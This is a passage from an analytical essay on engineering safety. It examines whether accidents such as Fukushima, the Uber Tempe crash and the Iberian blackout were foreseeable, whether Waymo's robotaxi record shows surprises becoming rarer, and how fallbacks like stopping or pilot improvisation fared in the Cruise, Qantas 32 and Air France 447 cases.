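This objection is strong against abandoning a technology but much weaker against Perrow's milder proposals, such as building plants away from cities and making their owners pay for accidents. He also sees no engineering reason to store spent fuel in pools on top of reactors, where a power failure can endanger both. Storing it elsewhere would limit the harm from a surprise without requiring anyone to burn more coal.

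## Could past surprises have been foreseen?

How much effort engineers should put into a wider search for hazards depends partly on whether anyone could have foreseen most past surprises. If so, a better search might have caught them; otherwise, the effort is better spent on defences that work whatever the cause. Accident investigations are an obvious source of evidence, because investigators record what people knew and when.

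### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan sent a tsunami about 13 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The ground around the four worst-hit reactors was only 10 metres above the reference sea level. Water poured into the basements and ruined pumps, batteries and diesel generators, and three reactors melted down. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), a US study, traces how the plant's owner, TEPCO, had revised its estimate of the highest wave to expect:

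| Date | Basis of the estimate | Highest wave |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | Tsunami from the 1960 earthquake in Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | New method from Japan's society of civil engineers | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial: magnitude 8.2 earthquake anywhere along the Japan Trench | 10.2 m |
| 2008 | Trial: model of a tsunami that struck the region in 869 | 9.2 m |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer tide and sea-floor data | 6.1 m |
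| 2011 | Actual wave | about 13 m |

The real wave was about twice as high as the last official estimate. But the first of the 2008 trials had predicted that water would reach a height of 15.7 metres at one end of the site, and in 2011 it reached 15.5 metres.

There were other warnings. A 2001 study suggested that very large tsunamis might strike that coast every 800 to 1,100 years, and by 2011 it had been 1,142 years since the one in 869. Two papers published in 2007 and 2008 argued that magnitude 9 earthquakes could happen wherever one plate slides under another. Even so, the makers of the official hazard map, which divided north-eastern Japan into five zones, did not consider an earthquake that broke across several of them.

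TEPCO told the American committee that it had no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, that neither the government nor the civil engineers assumed one there, and that the source of the 869 tsunami was still uncertain. In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a spokesman described a trial as assuming "severe conditions without reasonable wave source models". The company asked the civil engineers to review their method, and the review would have produced a new one in 2013. According to The Hindu, TEPCO briefed the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the real tsunami, about studies suggesting a 10-metre one.

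The trial was less reliable than the close match between 15.7 and 15.5 metres suggests, because it assumed a much smaller earthquake than the one that happened. But TEPCO did not need the exact height to act. Sealing doorways or putting backup generators higher up would have made sense against a 10-metre wave, and might have given the operators more time against a bigger one. The National Research Council found the company's lack of urgency "puzzling", because TEPCO had raised pumps in response to much smaller revisions. The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre and was hit by a tsunami of about the same height. Its main site stood above the water, at 14.8 metres, and all three reactors shut down safely.

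When TEPCO built Fukushima Daiichi, it expected tsunamis but designed the plant for smaller ones than the tsunami that struck in 2011. By 2008 the company had considered one that large and set the possibility aside, although it may be fairer to say that it postponed the problem than that it dismissed it.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with one operator on board to take over in an emergency.

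The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Uber's software predicted where things would go partly by assigning them goals. A vehicle's goal might be to continue along its lane, for instance. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross, but only from their movement and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

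The automated driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and could have stopped in less than half that distance. It then switched between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. At each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her as stationary or as moving along the next lane, when she was walking steadily across the road. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but held off braking for a second in case of a false alarm. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down.

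Uber knew that people crossed there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had reported people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company trained operators to expect it. The NTSB concluded that this behavior "should be an anticipated safety risk" in a city, and its investigators listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the factors that contributed to the crash.

The crash best fits "imagined but dismissed" among the four kinds of unforeseen situation, although Uber had left the hazard to the operator rather than ignoring it. It also has features of an unforeseen combination. Giving pedestrians a crossing goal would probably not have saved the woman, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, to avoid radar interference, and had cut the number of operators from two to one.

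### The Iberian blackout

The electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, cutting power to more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by investigators for the association of Europe's grid operators, calls it the first blackout in Europe caused by excess voltage.

The mechanism involves reactive power, a component of alternating current that does no useful work but affects voltage. Equipment that absorbs it pulls the voltage down, while lightly loaded power lines produce it and push the voltage up. The collapse went roughly as follows:

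1. Shortly after noon, power began to oscillate across the grid. Operators calmed the oscillations by reconnecting lines and cutting exports to France. This left less current in each line, so the voltage rose.
2. From 12:32, some wind and solar plants reduced their output. In Spain, most such plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they now absorbed less, and the voltage rose further.
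3. Protective devices began to disconnect generators because the voltage was too high. The grid lost 355 megawatts near Granada at 12:32:57, 727 near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and another 928 almost immediately afterwards. Each loss removed more absorption and led to the next.
4. With too little generation left, the frequency fell, and automatic systems cut off customers to restore the balance. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, points out that this raised the voltage again, because those customers had also been absorbing reactive power.

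According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, engineers had designed the emergency plans mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency. This blackout was a different kind of event, and the automatic disconnections could not stop the collapse although they worked as designed.

The contributing factors were already known, however. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, reproduced charts from a 2023 Spanish engineering conference showing how often the voltage was too high and how many power plants had disconnected because of it. It added that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be able to control voltage, but had not used that ability. Spanish rules also left little margin, since they allowed up to 435 kilovolts on the main network and required some generators to stay connected only up to that same voltage.

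Bialek, an engineer at Imperial College London, says that the rise in voltage before the 28 April 2025 blackout was "NOT unexpected". People overlooked how damping oscillations would interact with controlling voltage. This is the clearest example of problems that were foreseen individually but not in combination. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) also attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, several of which engineers already had the technology to fix.

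### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down, injuring several people. Four weeks later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and that about 6,000 A320-family aircraft needed a fix. For most of them, the fix was an earlier version of the software in one of the flight control computers.

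Engineers have known since the 1970s that a single energetic particle can flip a bit in a memory chip, and that this happens more often at cruising altitude than on the ground. They design flight computers to detect and correct such errors. Since the remedy was to return to older software, the surprise was probably that the newer version handled corrupted data less well than the one before it. That would make this another unforeseen combination, in this case of a known physical effect and a routine update. This classification is tentative because Airbus's announcement did not explain what made the newer version vulnerable.

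### Finding a hazard and acting on it

In each of these four cases, somebody knew about the underlying danger. This supports the claim that surprises are often knowable, but it is a weaker argument for searching more widely than it first seems. Baybutt (2003), in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, points out that after analysts find a hazard, they still have to consider it serious enough to recommend a change, managers have to agree, and someone has to do the work before the accident happens. TEPCO and Uber failed at these later steps, so a more thorough search would have turned up hazards they already knew about.

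The blackout and the recall are better arguments for searching for hazards. Engineers knew the separate facts but had apparently not connected them. Methods such as STPA are designed to help analysts make those connections. An analyst who asked when reconnecting a power line would be unsafe might well have answered "when the voltage is already rising".

### Epistemic accidents

The sociologist John Downer argues that some accidents could not have been foreseen by any search. These accidents, which he calls epistemic accidents, happen because engineers relied on a belief that turned out to be false, although they had good reasons to hold it, often including tests. Unlike Charles Perrow's normal accidents, they don't require a complicated system. A single piece of metal can cause one if the theory about that metal is wrong. Downer expects them to be more common in innovative designs, where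 engineers have less experience with which to correct their theories.

His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, about 18 feet of cabin roof tore off a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots managed to land. Boeing's engineers had foreseen that the metal could crack. They had fitted the fuselage with straps meant to stop a tear and turn it aside, so that a small flap would open and let the air out safely. They had tested this by driving blades into a pressurised fuselage.

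The tests simulated one large tear in otherwise sound metal. On the Aloha aircraft, the glue between overlapping panels had failed, and tiny cracks had grown around many neighbouring rivets. The cracks joined up, and the straps did not stop them. A hazard analyst who had relied on the test results to predict what would happen if the fuselage cracked would have been wrong.

Better inspection could have prevented the accident even if nobody had corrected the theory about the straps, which was an honest mistake. Boeing had warned airlines about failing glue years beforehand, and US regulators had ordered inspections of some of the joints in 1987. Investigators put much of the blame on the airline's maintenance programme for missing the damage.

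Downer's argument still applies where nobody has found a symptom to inspect for. The 2011 earthquake partly fits his description, because seismologists had good historical grounds for expecting smaller ones. The Moerdijk explosion also partly fits, because early tests had found the catalyst safe. In both cases the belief was reasonable at first but became less so as evidence against it accumulated. A company can guard against this by writing down the beliefs its design depends on and rechecking them every few years, which is much easier than imagining every accident.

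### What systematic data exist

A handful of famous accidents can't show how often surprises are foreseeable. Finding out would require comparing many accidents with the hazard lists that existed beforehand.

Lindhout, Kingston-Howlett and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing unknown risk*, come closest to answering this question. They state that there is a "significant gap" between the scenarios that chemical companies foresee and the major accidents that occur, citing earlier works by Kleindorfer and colleagues and by Dort. They do not report how many of the accidents the companies had foreseen, so the size of the gap remains unknown.

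They do present an inventory of 44 types of poorly controlled risk, drawn from the experience of regulators in the Dutch chemical industry, and sort it by how much people know:

| State of knowledge | Types of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known well enough to act on | 9 | A known danger still waiting on the action list |
| Partly understood | 18 | A danger considered too unlikely to control |
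| Known mainly by the conditions that produce it | 9 | Expertise lost when staff leave |
| Little more than a suspicion | 7 | Unknown design flaws |
| Wholly unknown | 1 | A danger nobody could know about |

The inventory is evidence that companies leave many known problems unsolved, which agrees with what happened at Fukushima and Tempe. It is weaker evidence of how often surprises are truly unforeseeable. Only the last of its 44 categories covers such surprises, but that category could contain a single event or thousands. Inspectors are also bound to name more categories of risk they recognise than of risk they don't.

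Baybutt's reasons why competent teams miss scenarios cover all four kinds of unforeseen situation. A team may never have heard of the physical process involved, or the process may be new to science. It may discuss a possible accident and dismiss it, often because no member has experienced anything similar or because the plant has run well for years. It may record the wrong version of an accident as the worst. Because teams divide a plant into sections to make the work manageable, they easily miss accidents whose causes lie in different sections.

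More effort does not always help. Baybutt argues that applying one published 46-page checklist of questions throughout a study would exhaust the team and cancel the benefit. The paper gives no figures for how often each problem occurs, and it is partly meant to defend analysts against lawyers who treat every missed accident as negligence. Still, most of the reasons it gives for missed accidents concern people's attention, knowledge and judgement, and only one concerns phenomena that nobody had yet discovered.

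### Hindsight and selection

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, giving different people different endings. They rated the ending they were given as more likely than other readers did, and were mostly unaware that it had influenced them.

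TEPCO's 2008 calculations and Uber's training for operators predate the accidents, so they are solid evidence that people had thought of the hazards. But investigators read them knowing the outcome, and this hindsight bias affects how alarming they seem. At the time, the vital fact may have been "buried in a haystack of paper", as Baybutt puts it.

To judge how well a warning predicts an accident, we also need to know how often similar warnings are not followed by one. Suppose investigators find a serious written warning before 90% of accidents. If 85% of comparable plants without an accident have equally serious written warnings, a warning multiplies the odds of an accident by only 90/85, or about 1.06. If only 9% of them do, it multiplies the odds by 10. Nobody knows which figure is closer because, as Perrow complains, investigators rarely check plants that had no accident.

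Accidents can also look less foreseeable than they are because the prevented ones leave no report. Suppose a good search could reveal eight of ten potential accidents, and engineers find and prevent seven. Only one of the three accidents that still occur was discoverable, so someone who studies only those three will conclude that most accidents are unforeseeable, although the search prevented 70% of the original ten. Onagawa is an unusual case of prevention because events at a neighbouring plant showed what might have happened there.

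As with the reactor's blocked intake, the answer also depends on how specifically an accident is described:

| Accident | A description people had foreseen | A description they apparently had not |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | A tsunami floods the plant | An earthquake breaks several zones at once and sends a 13-metre wave |
| Tempe | Someone crosses away from a crosswalk | The software keeps relabelling a person with a bicycle and forgets her path |
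| Iberian blackout | High voltage disconnects a power plant | Calming oscillations helps set off a chain of disconnections |
| A320 recall | Radiation flips a bit in a computer | One software version lets corrupted data move the aircraft |
| Aloha | Metal fatigue cracks the fuselage | Many small cracks join up and run past the straps |

People who believe in hazard search tend to use the middle column, and sceptics use the last one. A fair test would use the least specific description that would still let engineers work out what to change. By that standard, "a tsunami above 10 metres" was specific enough at Fukushima, but "high voltage" was probably too vague in Spain.

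### A test with sealed hazard lists

Researchers could settle much of this by collecting hazard lists before anyone knows what will go wrong. The operator of each plant or vehicle fleet would deposit a list with an independent body before starting operation. A second team, using a different method and more time, would analyse the same design and deposit its own list, and nobody could alter either list later.

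After an accident, one group of researchers would write a short factual description of it without seeing any hazard lists. Coders would then receive the description and several lists, one from that plant and the others from similar plants, without knowing which was which. They would mark every list that described the accident in enough detail to suggest a remedy. If the plant's own list matched no more often than the others, the apparent foresight would be only general knowledge of the industry. The coders should also judge some invented accidents, because a list that is long and vague enough will match anything.

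Accidents on the first list would be failures to act or to do enough. The number found only by the second team would measure how much a wider search adds. The share on neither list would be an upper limit on the share that was unforeseeable, since a third team might have found some of those accidents.

Researchers would need about 96 accidents to estimate such a share to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. If each plant has a reportable accident once in 20 years, 200 plants would supply that many in about a decade. Researchers could finish sooner by including near misses, or by using old hazard analyses if coders work from the original dated files. US rules have required these analyses at many chemical plants since 1992. The fertilizer plant study that Leveson cites resembles a small part of this design but covered only one accident.

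The companies would also need legal protection for the lists they deposit. Baybutt notes that lawyers may argue negligence when a hazard analysis missed an accident, and a sealed document showing that the company had found the hazard and rejected it could be even more damaging. Without legal protection, analysts would have a reason to leave out hazards their employers did not intend to fix.

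## Do surprises become rarer with experience?

A company may be able to eliminate surprises without foreseeing them all. If its cars contain a limited number of hidden problems and engineers repair each one as it appears, failures should become rarer with every million miles, and measuring and patching would be enough. Under Koopman's heavy-tail argument, however, new causes could keep turning up for as long as the cars drive. Robotaxis are the best-recorded test, because US companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, also publishes its mileage.

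### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It gives the differences and percentages, from which the approximate counts follow:

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
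|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police crash reports and official mileage figures for the counties where the cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary widely within a city. For crashes with any injury, they also adjust for the 32% not reported to the police. They make no such adjustment for serious injuries, which probably favours human drivers slightly. Waymo's own count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

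Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the reduction. Even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, about nine crashes, the reduction would be 85%. Waymo takes the severity of these crashes from police reports, and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report. If the unknown cases included three more serious crashes, the reduction would be 90%. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

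Robotaxis also often have nobody inside to injure, which can lower their injury rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless cars from several companies with human-driven ones. Among crashes above a set severity, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, against 66% of the human-driven ones. Counting only robotaxis with passengers raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. That is a good answer for the overall comparison, though empty cars may still account for some of the reduction in injuries.

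*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports an independent study that points the same way. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one. According to Collision Repair Mag, the Austin figure covers only about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result greatly.

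These averages are strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on city streets, but weak evidence that they are getting safer, because Waymo pools the results from all its software versions. An earlier study by Waymo's researchers, which Jang cites, found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, almost the same as the 82% after 271 million. The company has since entered new areas and refined its benchmark, so the cars could have improved somewhat even though the percentage barely changed. But the record looks more like that of a system that was good from the beginning than one that improved steadily as Waymo fixed its faults.

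### The school-bus repair

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars usually stopped, but in September 2025 some began to set off again too early. Waymo explained why in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting behind a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

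This fault arose later, when a change to one part of the cars' software made an old feature dangerous. New releases can therefore add surprises as well as remove them.

Waymo found the problem partly through its own monitoring, updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall in December. No car had hit anyone. But in a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the cars in those five cases may not have received the update yet.

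That excuse does not apply to the incident on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had recognised that it needed help, so correcting its priorities could not have prevented this failure. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another case on 25 March, while children were boarding.

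In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the repair had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the repair was complete. The repair may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose that 40 of 100 incidents happened in the nine weeks between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair, and 60 in the next 35 school weeks. The weekly number would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.7, or by about 60%, even as the fleet grew. Outsiders can't do the real calculation because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo replied that it has received no citations since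 March.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025. Within a year, its cars had repeatedly driven into lanes closed for roadworks. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers the events up to June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) cover the later ones.

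| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix pass ramp closure signs and enter planned roadworks | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how cars learn of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, recalls 3,871 cars in June and updates their software |
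| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes | Corrective actions and restrictions |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a closure on Highway 101 | California bans Waymo from its freeways from 11 November |
| 10 November | A car uses the shoulder to try to pass police who are slowing traffic | The same ban |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering places where people were working. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in other states too. Later in November it issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. The first concerned closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from those incidents, but it had no permanent remedy yet. The second concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Waymo had already updated the software for that.

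The 13 entries in April and May happened on only three days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same set of cones, so the entries may come from only a few separate situations. For the same reason, one unusual closure can send several cars towards the same road crew.

### Familiar hazards in new variants

Waymo had foreseen roadworks and school buses, which appear in every driver's handbook, and had designed its cars to respond to both. The cars had difficulty recognising particular versions and ranking them correctly against other dangers. In Phoenix, the cars missed signs on a ramp. In the Bay Area, some entered closed lanes because the software gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard. In an Atlanta case that NHTSA investigated, a car approached a school bus from a side street and turned across the front of it, near children who were getting off.

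Each repair covered the causes that engineers had identified, but the same hazard could arise in other ways. Better information about planned closures helps with a ramp closure that the highway authority has announced, but less with a gap between cones. The broader June update improved the recognition of roadworks, gave them higher priority and slowed the car in suspected roadworks, but cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn. Koopman's two fleets differ in how many causes of surprise they have, and these cases suggest that a single familiar hazard can have many causes.

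Flooded roads caused similar trouble. In May 2026, Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026) because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. While developing a final remedy, Waymo limited driving in certain weather and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has had a recall over smoke.

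Waymo kept its cars away from floods and freeways while engineers worked on the problems there. This protects people immediately, whatever caused the problems. It also means that the driverless fleet gains no experience in the conditions it handles badly, though Waymo plans to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car.

### Whether the averages and the recalls conflict

The recalls and the averages can both be accurate, because the recalls mostly concern dangerous behaviour that injured nobody, while the averages count crashes. For example, if the fleet illegally passed 200 school buses in a year, and each pass had a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring a child, we would expect 0.2 serious injuries, compared with the 55 serious crashes that Waymo's cars apparently avoided.

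Human drivers make these mistakes too, and five of the six vehicles that passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January were not Waymo's. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers are, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). That may be true, but nobody can check it without knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered and what share of human drivers pass one illegally.

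The good average does not settle whether California was right to act. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, so crashes there would not change the 95% figure. It also excludes harm without a crash, such as robotaxis blocking junctions during a power cut. And a fleet that is safer than human drivers overall can be more dangerous than them in a particular place. Road workers have good reason to object to extra danger where they work, even if the same cars make their trip home safer.

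A behaviour that has caused no harm so far may still be dangerous. In one of the Austin cases, a car passed a stopped school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

### Data that would show convergence

The number of recalls is a poor guide to whether surprises are becoming rarer, because the fleet has grown. Waymo's recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covered 444 vehicles, about a tenth as many as each of the recalls in November 2026. Waymo filed two recalls in 2024, by the end of which its cars had driven about 50 million miles, and decided on four more over the next 220 million miles, to June 2026. By this rough calculation, the rate fell from one recall per 25 million miles to one per 55 million. But if the rate had not changed, there would still be about a 30% chance of finding at least two of the six recalls in the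 first 50 million miles. Companies and regulators also have some discretion over what deserves a recall.

A better measure would be new types of failure per million miles. Outside researchers would define the types in advance, so that Waymo could not classify a new failure as another example of an old one. If the number of new types fell from 20 to 10 to 5 over successive stretches of 50 million miles, surprises would be becoming rarer, whereas a count that stayed near 20 would show no such decline. Good–Turing estimates from the same log could reveal the trend earlier. The researchers would also have to mark each software release and each expansion, since a jump after either would mean that the change had introduced new types of failure.

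To show whether its repairs last, Waymo would need to publish its failure rate per encounter, such as illegal passes per 10,000 stopped school buses, before and after each repair. Its cars record what they see, so it could probably count the encounters. By the rule of three, 30,000 encounters without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the cars fail less than once in 10,000 encounters. The period without citations is much weaker evidence because it includes the summer holidays and because a citation requires someone to notice the violation and issue a ticket. The first known failure of the faulty software did not lead to a citation.

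If experience carries over between cities, the first million miles in each new city should produce fewer failures than the first million in the previous one, after adjusting for how difficult the streets are. Waymo publishes only running totals, but they are encouraging. Its cars had no serious-injury crashes in 30 million miles in Austin and Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about five or six. Paoletto reports that Waymo now operates in 15 US cities, but the published comparison with human drivers covers only five areas. None of the five gets much snow, so neither Waymo's record nor the human benchmark shows how the cars would cope with a northern winter.

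## Should a system stop or improvise?

Some surprises will still happen even if they become rarer, and a system has only seconds or minutes to respond to one. Runtime monitors and novelty detectors switch the system to a fallback. For most machines the fallback is to stop, which protects people only if stopping is safe. People who favour judgement rely instead on skill that carries over to situations nobody has practised. Accidents and simulator experiments have tested both assumptions.

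### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that it then pulled over with the woman pinned between its wheels, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car's sensors had tracked both the woman and the other vehicle, but its lidar (laser ranging) software then stopped detecting her. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports that the software mistook the impact for a side-on collision, so the car pulled over to the outermost lane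 instead of making an emergency stop.

Pulling over is often better than stopping in a traffic lane, where a car can cause a second crash or block an ambulance. Cruise had therefore given its cars more than one way to stop, but the software had to choose between them just after a crash, when it was least likely to have a correct picture of what had happened. A safer default after an unexplained impact is to stay still until a person has looked, even if some cars then block a lane after trivial bumps. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. The company's description of the defect, quoted by NHTSA, was that after some collisions a car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

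### The San Francisco power cut

Stopping can also fail when too many machines do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Occasionally, though, a car sends a request for confirmation before it goes. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

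Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. A single car that waits half a minute at a junction does little harm, but many cars waiting at once hold up buses, fire engines and one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as independent.

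Waymo's main remedy is to send its cars information about regional outages so that they cross junctions "more decisively" when the traffic lights are out. The company has in effect concluded that its cars were stopping too readily. That is probably right for this situation, since the rule for unlit signals is simple and the cars were already designed to follow it. But Waymo does not report how many cars stalled, how long they waited or how often a car made a mistake while crossing, so outsiders cannot compare the risks of the old and new policies.

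In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman argued that if a company handles a blackout badly, regulators should require proof that its cars would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could be much harder, because rubble might cover the places where cars would park, and the mobile network connecting them to remote staff might fail.

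### Two flights that could not stop

An aircraft cannot stop safely in mid-flight. When its automation can no longer handle a situation, it usually hands control to the pilots, and the outcome then depends on how well they improvise.

On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in one engine of Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, about four minutes after it left Singapore. Fragments tore through the left wing and damaged about 650 wires. The damage exceeded what the model in regulators' guidance predicted for such a failure. The aircraft lost part of its braking, hydraulic, electrical and fuel systems, and the cockpit display showed a long series of warnings, many with a procedure to follow.

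According to the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, the aircraft was still controllable and had ample fuel, so the pilots decided to circle near the airport while they worked through the procedures, which took about 50 minutes. They reviewed that decision frequently. One pilot went into the cabin to look at the wing. When messages about the fuel system appeared, the crew chose not to move any more fuel between tanks because they did not know whether the system was intact. Before landing, they tested how the aircraft handled, then tested it again as they lowered the flaps and landing gear. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway.

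The crew then had to decide whether to evacuate. Fuel was leaking near very hot brakes, and one engine would not shut down. Firefighters were covering the fuel with foam, so the pilots kept everyone on board until stairs arrived on the other side of the aircraft. Nobody on board was hurt.

Air France flight 447 had a much smaller technical fault. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when its airspeed readings briefly disagreed, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure speed. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French investigators' account, in which the autopilot then disconnected and "inappropriate control inputs" destabilised the flight path. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost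 speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up.

Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the copilot mostly kept raising it. The airspeed readings agreed again after about a minute, but the aircraft was already stalling. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died. The stall warning probably added to the confusion. It sounded for 54 seconds and then stopped because the measured speeds had become invalid. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to make things worse.

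The Qantas crew had several advantages over the crew of Air France 447. Their autopilot kept working for most of the flight. They had five pilots in the cockpit, two of them only because the flight included a training check. Air France 447 had two until the captain returned about a minute and a half into the emergency. Most importantly, the Qantas crew had time, partly because they chose to circle in a holding pattern, the closest an aircraft can come to stopping, instead of landing at once. The Air France pilots had a similar option, since an aircraft in steady cruise will normally keep flying if the pilots leave its nose angle and engine power roughly as they were.

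Qantas 32 is a fair example of the graceful extensibility that David Woods describes, but the pilots improvised less than the flight's reputation suggests. The ATSB found that they managed the emergency "in accordance with standard operating procedures and practices". They used their own judgement mainly where a procedure might have been written for an intact aircraft.

### Familiar emergencies in unexpected form

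Two flights that differed in so many ways are little evidence of how well pilots usually cope. In a simulator, researchers can repeat the same emergency and change only whether the pilots expect it. Stephen Casner and colleagues did this in 2013 with 18 airline pilots and three emergencies that airlines routinely practise: a stall, wind shear close to the ground and an engine failure on take-off. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* reports that pilots responded more slowly and carried out the procedures less well when the emergency surprised them.

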